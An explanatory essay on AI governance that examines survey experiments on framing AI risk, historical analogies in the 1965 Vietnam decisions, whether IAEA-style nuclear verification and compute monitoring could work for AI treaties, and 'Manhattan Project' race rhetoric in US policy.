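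Many people worry about AI, but few rank it among their top concerns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls in which a steady share of about 60% say they are concerned about losing control of AI. The paper's own survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries found that only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Yet people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. A comparison might therefore work by making people more worried, or by leading them to give a worry they already have higher priority.

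GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that survey results depend heavily on how the question is framed, but adding arguments to the question made little difference in an April 2023 YouGov poll. YouGov asked three groups of Americans whether they supported a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 58% when the question included no arguments, 61% with an argument in favour, and 60% with arguments on both sides.

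The closest thing to a test of the nuclear comparison was a side-experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. The study gave Americans articles about AI in two versions, one describing the systems as thinking and deciding and the other describing them as mechanisms. The wording made little or no difference to whom people blamed for harm, whether they expected humans to lose control, or what they thought of AI's effect on society.

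To check that reading could change people's minds, the researchers gave 97 other people a "Doomsday" packet of three published articles. One passage warned that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". There was overwhelming evidence that these readers became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society, and strong evidence that they had less faith in safety testing.

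The packet made people gloomier but did not change whom they held responsible for harm, so it did only part of what a frame does. The result was inconclusive on the loss of human control, the main subject of such warnings. The test also compared the same people before and after, with no separate group reading something else, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the one nuclear sentence.

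Other experiments test messages that are close to comparisons. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a national survey experiment, people who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than people who read about it as a "Pandora's box". Pictures alone, including ones of menacing film robots, had no effect. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) told some of 2,142 Americans about AI's environmental benefits, which made them less willing to regulate AI and more willing to subsidise its adoption. Another experiment, on 1,200 Americans, compared emotional tones in messages about extinction. The fearful message raised people's sense of the risk most, but the hopeful one raised support for regulation most, partly by persuading people that regulation could work. Similarly, Benford found that peace activists felt less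 able to act the more they stressed the danger.

Trippenbach and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that campaigners should mostly leave extinction out. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and those about extinction did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and harm to children did best. The researchers are campaigners who want strict rules on catastrophic risk, so the result is inconvenient for their cause. A message that comes last can still have some effect, as the experiment on emotional tone suggests.

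They also have to explain why nuclear war, which is just as abstract, once mobilised millions. They answer that many viewers of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film showing an American city after a nuclear attack, could remember bombed cities from the Second World War. If that is right, comparing AI to the bomb relies on that memory, and the comparison gets weaker as the people who have it die. COVID-19 is a more recent memory, though perhaps one that people would rather not revisit.

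Left to themselves, people mostly reach for other images. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and give a reason. They sorted 11,790 answers into 20 dominant metaphors, among them a tool, a brain, a god and a thief. Someone's metaphor, together with how warm, competent and human it made AI seem, explained about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI. People who called it a god or a brain trusted it more, and people who called it a thief trusted it less. This does not show that the metaphor caused the trust, since somebody who already distrusts AI is likely to choose "thief". (The paper cites the beast and virus experiments as settled fact.)

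Nobody seems to have given people the same passage about AI with a nuclear, tobacco or pandemic comparison, or with none, and then asked whether they would prefer inspectors, lawsuits, stockpiles or a ban. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes the most thorough programme of message testing, with 7,867 adults in three survey experiments. But its messages were about bias, and its initial metaphors included an amplifier, a telescope and a rigged game. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of the academic work, lists AI safety among the subjects whose metaphors scholars have yet to analyse.

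To reliably detect an effect of 0.11 standard deviations, the missing experiment would need about 1,300 people for each comparison it tested, many times the 97 who read the Doomsday packet.

Until someone runs that experiment, the pooled studies give the best guess. On a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, their effects of 0.11 to 0.22 standard deviations come to roughly four to nine percentage points after one reading with no opposing argument. That could decide a close referendum, but it is small next to party loyalty and may not last, since most of these experiments question people minutes after they read. A campaign could add to the effect by repeating its message for years, but its opponents will repeat comparisons of their own.

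### Three wars in 1965

A small number of officials create treaties and agencies, and researchers can't randomly assign analogies to them, so the evidence on governments is historical. The most careful case study is *Analogies at War* (1992) by the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong. It examines President Lyndon Johnson's decisions in 1965 to begin the sustained bombing of North Vietnam and send large American ground forces to South Vietnam.

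President Johnson's advisers used historical precedents to argue about Vietnam. One was Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938. The lesson drawn from it was that giving in to an aggressor leads to a bigger war, which was a reason to fight but offered little guidance on how. Another was Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954. The lesson drawn from it was that a foreign army would lose a war against a nationalist movement, and George Ball, the under secretary of state, used the French experience to argue for cutting America's losses.

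Khong argues that the comparison with Korea mattered most. The United States had stopped a communist invasion there in 1950, so it could presumably do so again in Vietnam. But China had entered the Korean War after American troops advanced towards its border. Someone applying both lessons would intervene while taking care not to provoke China, and Johnson did much the same. He increased the bombing gradually and did not invade North Vietnam. This is Khong's best argument, because many theories explain why Johnson fought, but fewer explain why he rejected both withdrawal and the harsher options his generals wanted.

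One precedent can support opposite arguments. A Rockefeller Foundation essay on AI metaphors recalls the same debate, but in its account Korea is "a quagmire to be avoided". Some American officers did draw that lesson from the war and swore never to fight on the Asian mainland again. The Non-Proliferation Treaty can likewise be cited as an example of successful cooperation or of failure, since nine states have the bomb.

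Ball identified what was wrong with the Korean analogy in a memorandum of October 1964. He pointed out that in Korea the United States had a United Nations mandate, a stable government to defend and an army willing to fight beside it, and that the enemy had crossed a border in a conventional invasion. South Vietnam, by contrast, had a series of coups and an insurgency. Ball was applying the test of causes from the philosophy of analogy, but he lost the argument.

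Khong explains this with the psychology of memory. People take the past case that comes to mind most easily, which tends to be recent, dramatic or part of their own lives, and they match it on surface features rather than causes. Dean Rusk, Johnson's secretary of state, for example, had been the State Department's senior official for the Far East when the Korean War began, and Ball had worked as a lawyer for the French government. Once people have an analogy, they use it to interpret new information and explain away what doesn't fit.

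Even a superficial resemblance to a past event can affect what people recommend. In an experiment by the psychologist Thomas Gilovich (1981), students read about an imaginary international crisis with a few irrelevant details that recalled either the Second World War or Vietnam. For example, refugees fled in boxcars in one version and in small boats in the other. Students who read the Second World War version recommended stronger intervention, although they did not rate the crisis as any more like that war.

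Sceptics think that leaders first decide for other reasons and then look for a precedent that makes the decision sound wise. Johnson feared that his opponents would accuse him of losing Vietnam, and the political scientist Larry Berman argues that he avoided a full mobilisation to protect his domestic reforms. These motives would explain the middle course even if the comparison with Korea had no influence on him.

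Khong replies that the advisers used the same analogies in secret meetings and memoranda, where they had no public to impress. This is a good reply but not a decisive one, because advisers also have to persuade each other and the president. Perhaps the better evidence is that Ball and his colleagues took the trouble to attack one another's precedents in writing, which they would have been unlikely to do if they thought the precedents had no influence on decisions.

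On a moderate reading, the analogies had little influence on whether Johnson fought and more on how he fought. That would still be a much larger effect than a shift of a few points in a poll, because a handful of people made the decision and each had a favourite precedent. But the evidence comes mainly from one well-documented case whose interpretation scholars dispute, and it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect.

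Officials who deal with AI are in some ways more exposed to this influence than Johnson's advisers, who knew a great deal about war. In surveys from 2022 and 2023, many American local policymakers said they felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and people rely more on precedents when a subject is unfamiliar. But it is hard to show that a precedent shaped a particular decision. In 2024, for example, a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for AI. Without records of the commission's private discussions, nobody can tell whether it got the idea from the Manhattan Project or only used the name to describe a programme it already favoured.

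Governments do not always use the comparison that people talk about most. Despite the talk of nuclear weapons, the European Union's AI Act draws on product safety law, as *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* points out. The EU has regulated the safety of toys, machinery and medical devices for decades. If Khong is right about where analogies come from, its officials were likely to think of AI as another product, whatever comparison campaigners put to them.

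## Do nuclear treaties and agencies offer a working model for AI?

Product safety law governs what companies sell in one market, so people who fear a worldwide AI catastrophe want rules that reach further. They most often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, as a model. Its inspectors check that countries with nuclear power stations are not secretly making bombs.

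### Following the uranium

A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that getting this material is the hardest step, while designing and assembling the bomb is relatively simple. Both materials are also rare and radioactive, so inspectors can find and measure them.

Control begins when a country that has promised not to build nuclear weapons tells the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and where. According to Krawec (2026), *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, the inventory for a single site includes the type of material, its quantity, its exact location, and whether it is in pellets, powder, gas or solution.

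Inspectors then visit the plant to measure the material, compare the building with its plans and install cameras. Afterwards they check that the amount of material there now equals the amount at the last inspection, plus what came in, minus what went out. The IAEA estimates that 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, may be enough for a bomb, and its inspectors use these amounts to judge how serious a discrepancy is.

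Finding a site that a country has not declared is much harder. The IAEA relies on tips from national intelligence agencies and its own limited information, and then needs permission to look. The early system concentrated on declared sites, and Baker finds that it repeatedly missed secret ones, most seriously in Iraq, which nearly built a bomb despite inspections. Governments responded by giving inspectors much stronger powers. Baker knows of no major failure under the strongest version of the system, but also knows of only a few serious attempts to cheat it.

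Countries accept nuclear inspections as part of a bargain set out in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. The five states it recognised as having nuclear weapons could keep them, but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and to let inspectors in. In return, they got a right to nuclear energy and help developing it. Almost every country joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, North Korea left, and all four now have nuclear weapons.

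Nuclear treaties and agencies work because anyone who wants a bomb needs a few kilograms of fissile metal, which inspectors can count. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that access to design information has often not been enough for a country to build a bomb. Inspectors can therefore track the metal without having to find out what a government intends or what its physicists know. This approach transfers to AI if AI also depends on a scarce physical input that can be counted.

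### An IAEA for AI, as its proposers describe it

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders made the best-known proposal, writing that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence (quoted in International Business Times, *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*). An international authority would have the power to inspect any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as compute. A week earlier, according to Quartz, Sam Altman had asked the US Senate for a domestic agency that would license large models, set safety standards and require audits. The first proposal corresponds to the IAEA, which mainly checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The second corresponds to national nuclear regulators, which license reactors and keep them from melting down.

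Altman's proposal has since changed. In February 2026 he was still calling for something like an IAEA, as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports. In May, OpenAI backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes an article in which, by July, he was proposing a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks, and give the technology to countries and companies that follow the rules. This is close to the NPT's bargain of access in return for restraint, but with inspectors much less prominent.

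His rivals prefer other models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block an AI model's release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants something like FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under federal supervision.

The most detailed proposal for an AI treaty modeled on nuclear ones comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with today's methods could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of more capable AI, possibly for decades. The draft treaty prohibits training runs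 above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. The draft also restricts research on better training methods and, as a last resort, permits sabotage and air strikes against anyone who builds superintelligence anyway.

### Software, companies and copies

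Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who have both worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, reject the nuclear model for AI entirely in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They call the nuclear regime an export cartel, which can work only while its members control something that nobody else can get without them, and they argue that no such thing exists for AI. They also point out that AI has uses across the economy and that its military value increases gradually, so an old AI model doesn't transform a country's position the way a single old atomic bomb does.

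Afina and Lewis, two nuclear specialists at the London think-tank Chatham House, had made a similar case in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023). They stress that routine inspections can detect tiny traces of enriched uranium and plutonium. AI is mostly software, and once a developer has released it openly there is little chance of containing it.

Another objection is that private companies build most AI. Companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). Private ownership makes agreement harder, because companies have commercial reasons not to slow down, but it doesn't rule out inspection. Private companies own many of the world's nuclear power stations, and the IAEA inspects those too, because a state that signs the treaty becomes responsible for making its companies comply. A state could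 take on the same responsibility for data centres.

Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that a breakthrough in superintelligence might give its owner a lasting lead, which limits the point about gradual military value. That objection is therefore strong against an agency for AI in general but much weaker against the MIRI draft, which is almost entirely about superintelligence. AI's generality is a problem for both proposals. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and a country can do without it more easily than it could do without computing.

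The strongest objection to the nuclear model is that AI models can be copied. Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on chips, concede that nuclear history contains no parallel to the release of a model's weights. Anyone with moderate skill who downloads the weights avoids the compute bottleneck, because running a model takes far less compute than training it. It is as if a country could enrich uranium once and then send copies to everyone for free.

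### Can chips play the part of uranium?

The strongest reply is that inspectors could track chips instead of software. Sastry and colleagues identify four properties of compute that would help a regulator. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Compute is also quantifiable, and it is excludable because suppliers can refuse to provide chips. Finally, very few companies make the chips or the machines used to produce them.

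Compute resembles uranium fairly closely. Miners dig up ore, and a plant enriches it into fuel or bomb material. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and a data centre uses the chips to train a model. But a chip is more like a centrifuge, the spinning machine that enriches uranium, than like uranium itself, since it does the processing and comes out unchanged. Compute is easier to control in one respect, because some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

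Horowitz and Kahn reply that this concentration is temporary, and that smugglers have already got large numbers of chips into China. Both points are true, but neither settles the matter. The nuclear suppliers' cartel has also leaked, and it still seems to have slowed the spread of the bomb. The answer depends on how much an inspector could find out by counting, which can be estimated roughly with a worked example.

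If governments adopted the MIRI thresholds, the largest legal training run would use 10²⁴ operations. An H100 chip can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that suits AI. If training gets half of that, each chip does 10¹⁵ a second, or about 2.6 × 10²¹ a month. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would need for such a run, and what share of a month's capacity it would use.

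| Chips at the site | Time for a run of 10²⁴ operations | Share of one month's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | About two years | More than the site can do |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 39% |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4% |
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | 0.4% |

An inspector could count the chips, check their serial numbers and read the electricity meter. That might be enough at a declared site with 1,000 chips, where a forbidden run would take up more than a third of the month and the owner would struggle to explain the missing time. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same run would use only 0.4% of the month's computing, and the owner could hide it by saying that the chips had spent the month answering customers' questions. Customer demand surely varies by more than that from day to day, so the inspector would also need a trustworthy record of what the chips had been doing.

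Nuclear inspectors have a milder version of this problem. A large plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel can handle eight tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1% measurement error comes to 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Cameras and seals partly compensate for this error.

Undeclared sites are a harder problem. At Epoch AI's middle estimate, the chips smuggled into China would fill 660 sites of 1,000 H100s. Each site would draw little more than a megawatt, about as much as an ordinary factory. Radiation detectors at ports won't find the chips either, because chips are not radioactive.

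The amount of computation needed to reach a given AI capability also shrinks. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by a factor of three every year. If uranium behaved that way, a bomb that needed 25 kilograms this year would need about 8 next year and less than 3 the year after, and the IAEA would have to keep lowering the amount that triggers its alarm. The MIRI draft restricts research because better algorithms would otherwise make its limits meaningless. This restriction is the draft's most disagreeable feature and the one with the weakest nuclear precedent. Governments have classified weapons research, but physicists could still publish on most of physics.

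Finally, inspectors could not count the copies of some models that already exist. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed limit. Its weights are free to download and fit on a portable hard drive, and the 16 chips that the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored are enough to run it.

The inspector also could not measure how dangerous any of these models is. Different experts can measure the same uranium sample and agree that it is 90% enriched. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that treaty monitors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that no method of examining AI systems yet produces evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

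Chips resemble uranium when someone trains a large new model, but hardly at all afterwards. Training is still worth monitoring. Sastry and colleagues think that controls on compute may influence when a capability spreads and to whom, rather than whether it spreads, which gives others time to prepare. Nuclear controls have kept most countries from ever getting the bomb, but chip controls probably won't achieve as much. A few months' delay has some value to people who defend computer systems, but perhaps none to people who think the first superintelligence would prevent any others from being built.

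### Reading the logs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways an inspector might learn what chips were doing. Like the IAEA, it divides the job into checking declared activity and looking for undeclared activity. Chips could keep a secure record of their own work, devices on the network cables could intercept data passing between chips, and inspectors could use sensors to compare a site's power use with the work its owner reports. The other three methods depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying.

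The methods that rely on people could start soon, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many staff know about a violation and how loyal they are. Nobody has built or thoroughly tested much of the technology for the other three, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around it until researchers make substantial progress. Simpler measures are closer to ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that within two years governments could jointly guard data centre gates to check that no chips go missing. American and Soviet inspectors did something similar at missile plants, and data centres already have fences and cameras.

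These methods are a poor match for the treaty that most needs them, MIRI's draft. Baker and colleagues consider activity that uses thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand chips running for three months do about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, 40 times the limit in the MIRI draft. The technology under study might therefore catch a frontier training run but miss many of the smaller runs that MIRI wants to prohibit.

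Krawec looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools and rated its feasibility. An open database of news, company announcements and leaks, like one the IAEA keeps on nuclear programmes, got a high rating because researchers could build it without anyone's consent. Tools like this, which could be copied now, would also work for almost any subject. Voluntary reports by developers got a middle rating. A full inventory of the hardware in each data centre, the closest equivalent of the uranium accounts, got a low rating because only an agency that does not yet exist could demand it.

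Baker's earlier study is more hopeful, for good reasons. Companies will object that inspections expose their secrets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, which is surely more sensitive than the location of a data centre. All the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors and later covered every nuclear site in a country, and the superpowers inspected each other's medium-range missiles before they allowed inspections of the long-range ones. Baker concludes that the difficulties could be reduced to a level that arms controllers have managed before, if engineers first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing what is on them and governments set up a limited system that they can expand quickly.

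### Three inspections or seven

Even if the engineers succeed, governments would still have to agree on how much checking is enough, and nuclear history is discouraging on that point. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union in early 1963 over a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban would require on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven.

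Both numbers were political judgements, not scientific calculations, about how much doubt a government could accept and how much spying it would tolerate, since inspectors also see other things. The two sides also disagreed over procedures and wording, and the talks on a full ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors on the ground.

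Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, takes as a test case a modest agreement in which the United States and China would not cap training, but would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors watch them. Even this could get caught in a loop. To confirm the size of a run, a monitor may need to know how many chips a site has, how they connect and how busy they are, which also reveals how fast a country can mobilise its computing power. A government that fears this will share less data, which leaves more doubt. Opponents at home will use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which expose more secrets.

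*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that tools which improve monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach if they also improve espionage. AI adds to this risk because a rival might store harmless-looking records and extract far more from them with next year's models.

Opponents of a ban on all nuclear tests argued that a cheat could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavern. This was possible, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions, and people who disliked the ban chose the most alarming ones. Opponents of a limit on compute can do the same. There will always be another way to split a training run between countries or hide it among other work, and they can cite each one as proof that the treaty is worthless. "We will not prove the negative," Daley writes. The aim should be to detect serious cheating early enough to respond.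 For AI, that means finding a forbidden run before the developer copies the model, because after that it is too late to prevent the violation.

All of this assumes that both governments want an agreement, which Daley does not claim to show. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), a hawkish American think-tank, thinks AI does not fit the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control. It sees AI as a contest of industrial strength, in which China would benefit if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. Inspections are meant to address this fear, but a government will pay for them only if it would accept restraint on both sides.

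An agency may also detect a violation without being able to stop it. In a Lawfare article on how the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart have fared with Iran, Syria and Russia, the AI policy researcher Akash Wasil concludes that anyone proposing an AI agency should expect similar defiance. A country can leave the NPT with three months' notice, as North Korea did. The MIRI draft requires a year's notice, and a departing country would also have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Its drafters admit they found little precedent for this, and it is hard to see who would make a nuclear-armed state comply.

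### Lessons that need no close likeness

Nuclear history may be useful even if every objection so far is right. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the political scientist Sophia Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. The works address four problem areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

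Hatz finds three uses for the comparison with nuclear weapons that don't require AI to be much like them. The comparison supplies concepts, such as stability and deterrence, for describing how rival powers behave, and warnings about what fails. It also makes bold proposals respectable, because serious people once made equally bold proposals about nuclear weapons. On this view, even the many critiques of an IAEA for AI are a benefit of the comparison, because working out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI teaches something about AI.

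That is a fair defence of the research, but a weaker one of advocates, who usually cite the IAEA because it succeeded. None of the three uses gives a reason to expect an AI inspectorate to succeed. The selection of works may also make the comparison look slightly better than it is. Hatz included only works that make recommendations for AI, so the 43 would not include a historian's study of the nuclear record that had nothing to recommend for AI.

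The Baruch Plan is both an encouraging precedent for international control of AI and a warning about it. In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control the world's fissionable raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear activities. No government would have had its own bomb programme. But the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. It rejected the plan and tested a bomb three years later.

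The Baruch Plan's failure is more relevant to AI than the offer itself, which appeals to people who want AI under international control because it shows that a great power once offered to give up its most powerful weapon. A RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which Hatz reviews, concludes that a rival won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Altman's US-led forum has the same weakness as the Baruch Plan. The MIRI draft does better with China, because it gives China an equal place on the governing council from the start, but it may do no better with India or France.

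Boudreaux and colleagues also explain why the NPT succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed. By the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted no other country to join them. The treaty didn't require either to give up its lead. Nothing similar exists for AI yet, because the United States and China both still think they can win.

### Did Hiroshima create a consensus?

Critics often say that Hiroshima showed everyone the danger of nuclear weapons, and that AI control has no such foundation. Afina and Lewis argue that the bombing proved the danger and that deep fear of nuclear war led to the IAEA and the NPT. Writing in 2023, they saw no comparable hard evidence for AI. AI agents have since broken into computer systems, but those break-ins are much weaker evidence than the destruction of a city.

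The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, who wrote a history of the IAEA, considers it too simple to say that horror at the bomb united the world behind nuclear controls. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she points out that the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade after the war to build, and that several leading figures thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading anyway. The dates support her. The IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, and the NPT came eleven years after that. By then the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested bombs. President Eisenhower proposed the agency partly to promote nuclear technology and to take attention off weapons, which also seems at odds with the idea of a world united by horror.

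According to Baker, negotiations got moving after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when two governments came close to using nuclear weapons but did not. This is more encouraging for AI advocates than the Hiroshima story, because it means that a warning event, a frightening incident short of catastrophe, might be enough. Less encouragingly, Sastry and colleagues cite the view that nuclear rules grew out of successive crises and ended up as a patchwork. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) calls for an international AI agency to be in place before a crisis. That may well be the best approach, but the nuclear precedent does not support it.

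Röhrlich also doubts that nuclear technology had a sharp line between peaceful and military use. Klyman and Piliero say it has hard lines that AI lacks, and enrichment levels do give inspectors something to measure. Yet most proliferation crises have been disputes over where the line is, and governments settled on the safeguards they could agree to rather than the most foolproof ones. Negotiators might draw a line for AI too, but it would have to concern conduct, such as testing before release or giving notice of large training runs, because no measurement of the software would supply one.

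### The model in 2026

Advocates are also borrowing from a weakened system. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) records that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. In May, the conference that reviews the NPT every five years ended without an agreed statement for the third time in a row, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, adds that American and Israeli attacks have not so far ended Iran's nuclear programme, and doubts that arms control between two superpowers can be adapted to a world with three.

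Uppsala University (2026) reports that verified arms control agreements boomed between the 1970s and the 1990s but have been disappearing for the past thirty years. It also reports that nearly 40% of all arms control agreements have no oversight.

Inspectors counted missiles under New START for years. Perry World House blames the treaty's end on the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal, neither of which has anything to do with whether inspection works. The NPT is still in force, and there are nine nuclear states, the same number as when North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006. But an AI treaty between Washington and Beijing would depend on the same relationship that has kept China out of nuclear limits, and it would have to cover a technology that both countries want more of.

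### Did safety rules stifle nuclear power?

Opponents of regulation take the opposite lesson from the nuclear age. In their account, people exaggerated the danger, regulators made reactors too expensive to build, and the world went on burning coal, which kills hundreds of times as many people for each unit of electricity. The investor Marc Andreessen made this argument in a 2023 manifesto against slowing down technology. If the argument is right, a licensing agency for AI could cause many deaths by delaying medicines and other benefits, and nobody could identify which people died because of the delay.

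The argument is about domestic regulators such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, not the IAEA, whose inspections account for uranium and add little to the cost of a power station. The argument is partly true. American reactors became far more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s, in part because regulators changed the requirements during construction and builders had to tear out finished work.

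The timing does not fit the simple account that regulation stopped reactor building in the United States. Utilities later cancelled every American reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and the accident at Three Mile Island, which led to the harshest tightening of the rules, did not happen until 1979. Demand for electricity had been growing more slowly since the oil shock of 1973, and high interest rates were ruinous for projects that took a decade. In Joule in 2020, Eash-Gates and colleagues traced more than half of the rise in American reactor costs between 1976 and 1987 to things outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers, and found that safety rules explained only part of the growing cost of containment buildings. France also regulated its reactors, and it built most of its fleet in about fifteen years by repeating a few standard designs.

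Accidents also badly harmed the industry. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors for a time and Germany decided to close its own for good. A rule that prevents such accidents therefore protects the industry as well as people living nearby.

Whether the argument transfers to AI depends on why delay was so expensive. A utility borrows billions before it sells any electricity, and pays interest for every month that the reactor stands unfinished. An AI company that waits loses some of its lead instead. Hassabis has proposed that companies submit new models for review 30 days before launch, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). The best free models are only about three months behind, so a month's review would use up a third of the lead over them if their developers did not have to wait as well. Companies could probably bear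 that, especially since they can use the new model themselves in the meantime, but not a licence that took years, as a reactor's can. The nuclear experience therefore supports quick reviews and stable requirements, but it is a poor argument against having reviews or requirements at all.

Several of the works that Hatz reviews recommend borrowing from reactor safety rather than arms control. They propose a single regulator with technical expertise, compulsory reports of accidents and near misses, clear liability, and a requirement that developers show in advance that risks stay below a set level. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, likewise argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than international frameworks. The reactor-safety measures don't depend on a scarce material or a treaty with China, but they do require an operator whom the regulator can inspect,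 fine or shut down. A reactor always has one, because it can't be copied. A model that a company runs on its own servers has one too, but an open-weight model may have thousands, and the regulator won't know who most of them are.

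## Does comparing AI to the atomic bomb encourage a race?

AI safety campaigners who mention the atomic bomb are usually thinking of the inspectors, test bans and reactor licences that came after 1945. American officials who mention it are often thinking of the earlier race to build the bomb before Germany could, and they conclude that the United States should hurry.

### Manhattan Project 2

The clearest example is a recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The commission, which advises Congress, asked it to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at all intellectual work. The proposal was more modest than its name. The commission wanted to give AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term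 contracts and top priority for defence supplies, and private companies would have kept building the models.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had gone further that summer. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the government would take charge, that the leading companies would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his) and that Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. He argued that start-ups could not keep out Chinese spies on their own.

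The Trump administration adopted the comparison in February 2025. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* reports that Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called for a "Manhattan Project 2" at the Tennessee site that enriched uranium for the first one. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was among those who accompanied him. According to WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*, Wright said that winning this race was as critical as winning the first, but his announcement was mainly about new nuclear energy to power AI. The Energy Department later posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", as quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*

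President Trump's November 2025 executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), opens with a "race for global technology dominance" and calls for an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. But its instructions don't tell anyone to build AGI. They require the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data, list at least 20 research problems in fields such as fusion and critical materials, and show within 270 days that the connected system works on at least one of them.

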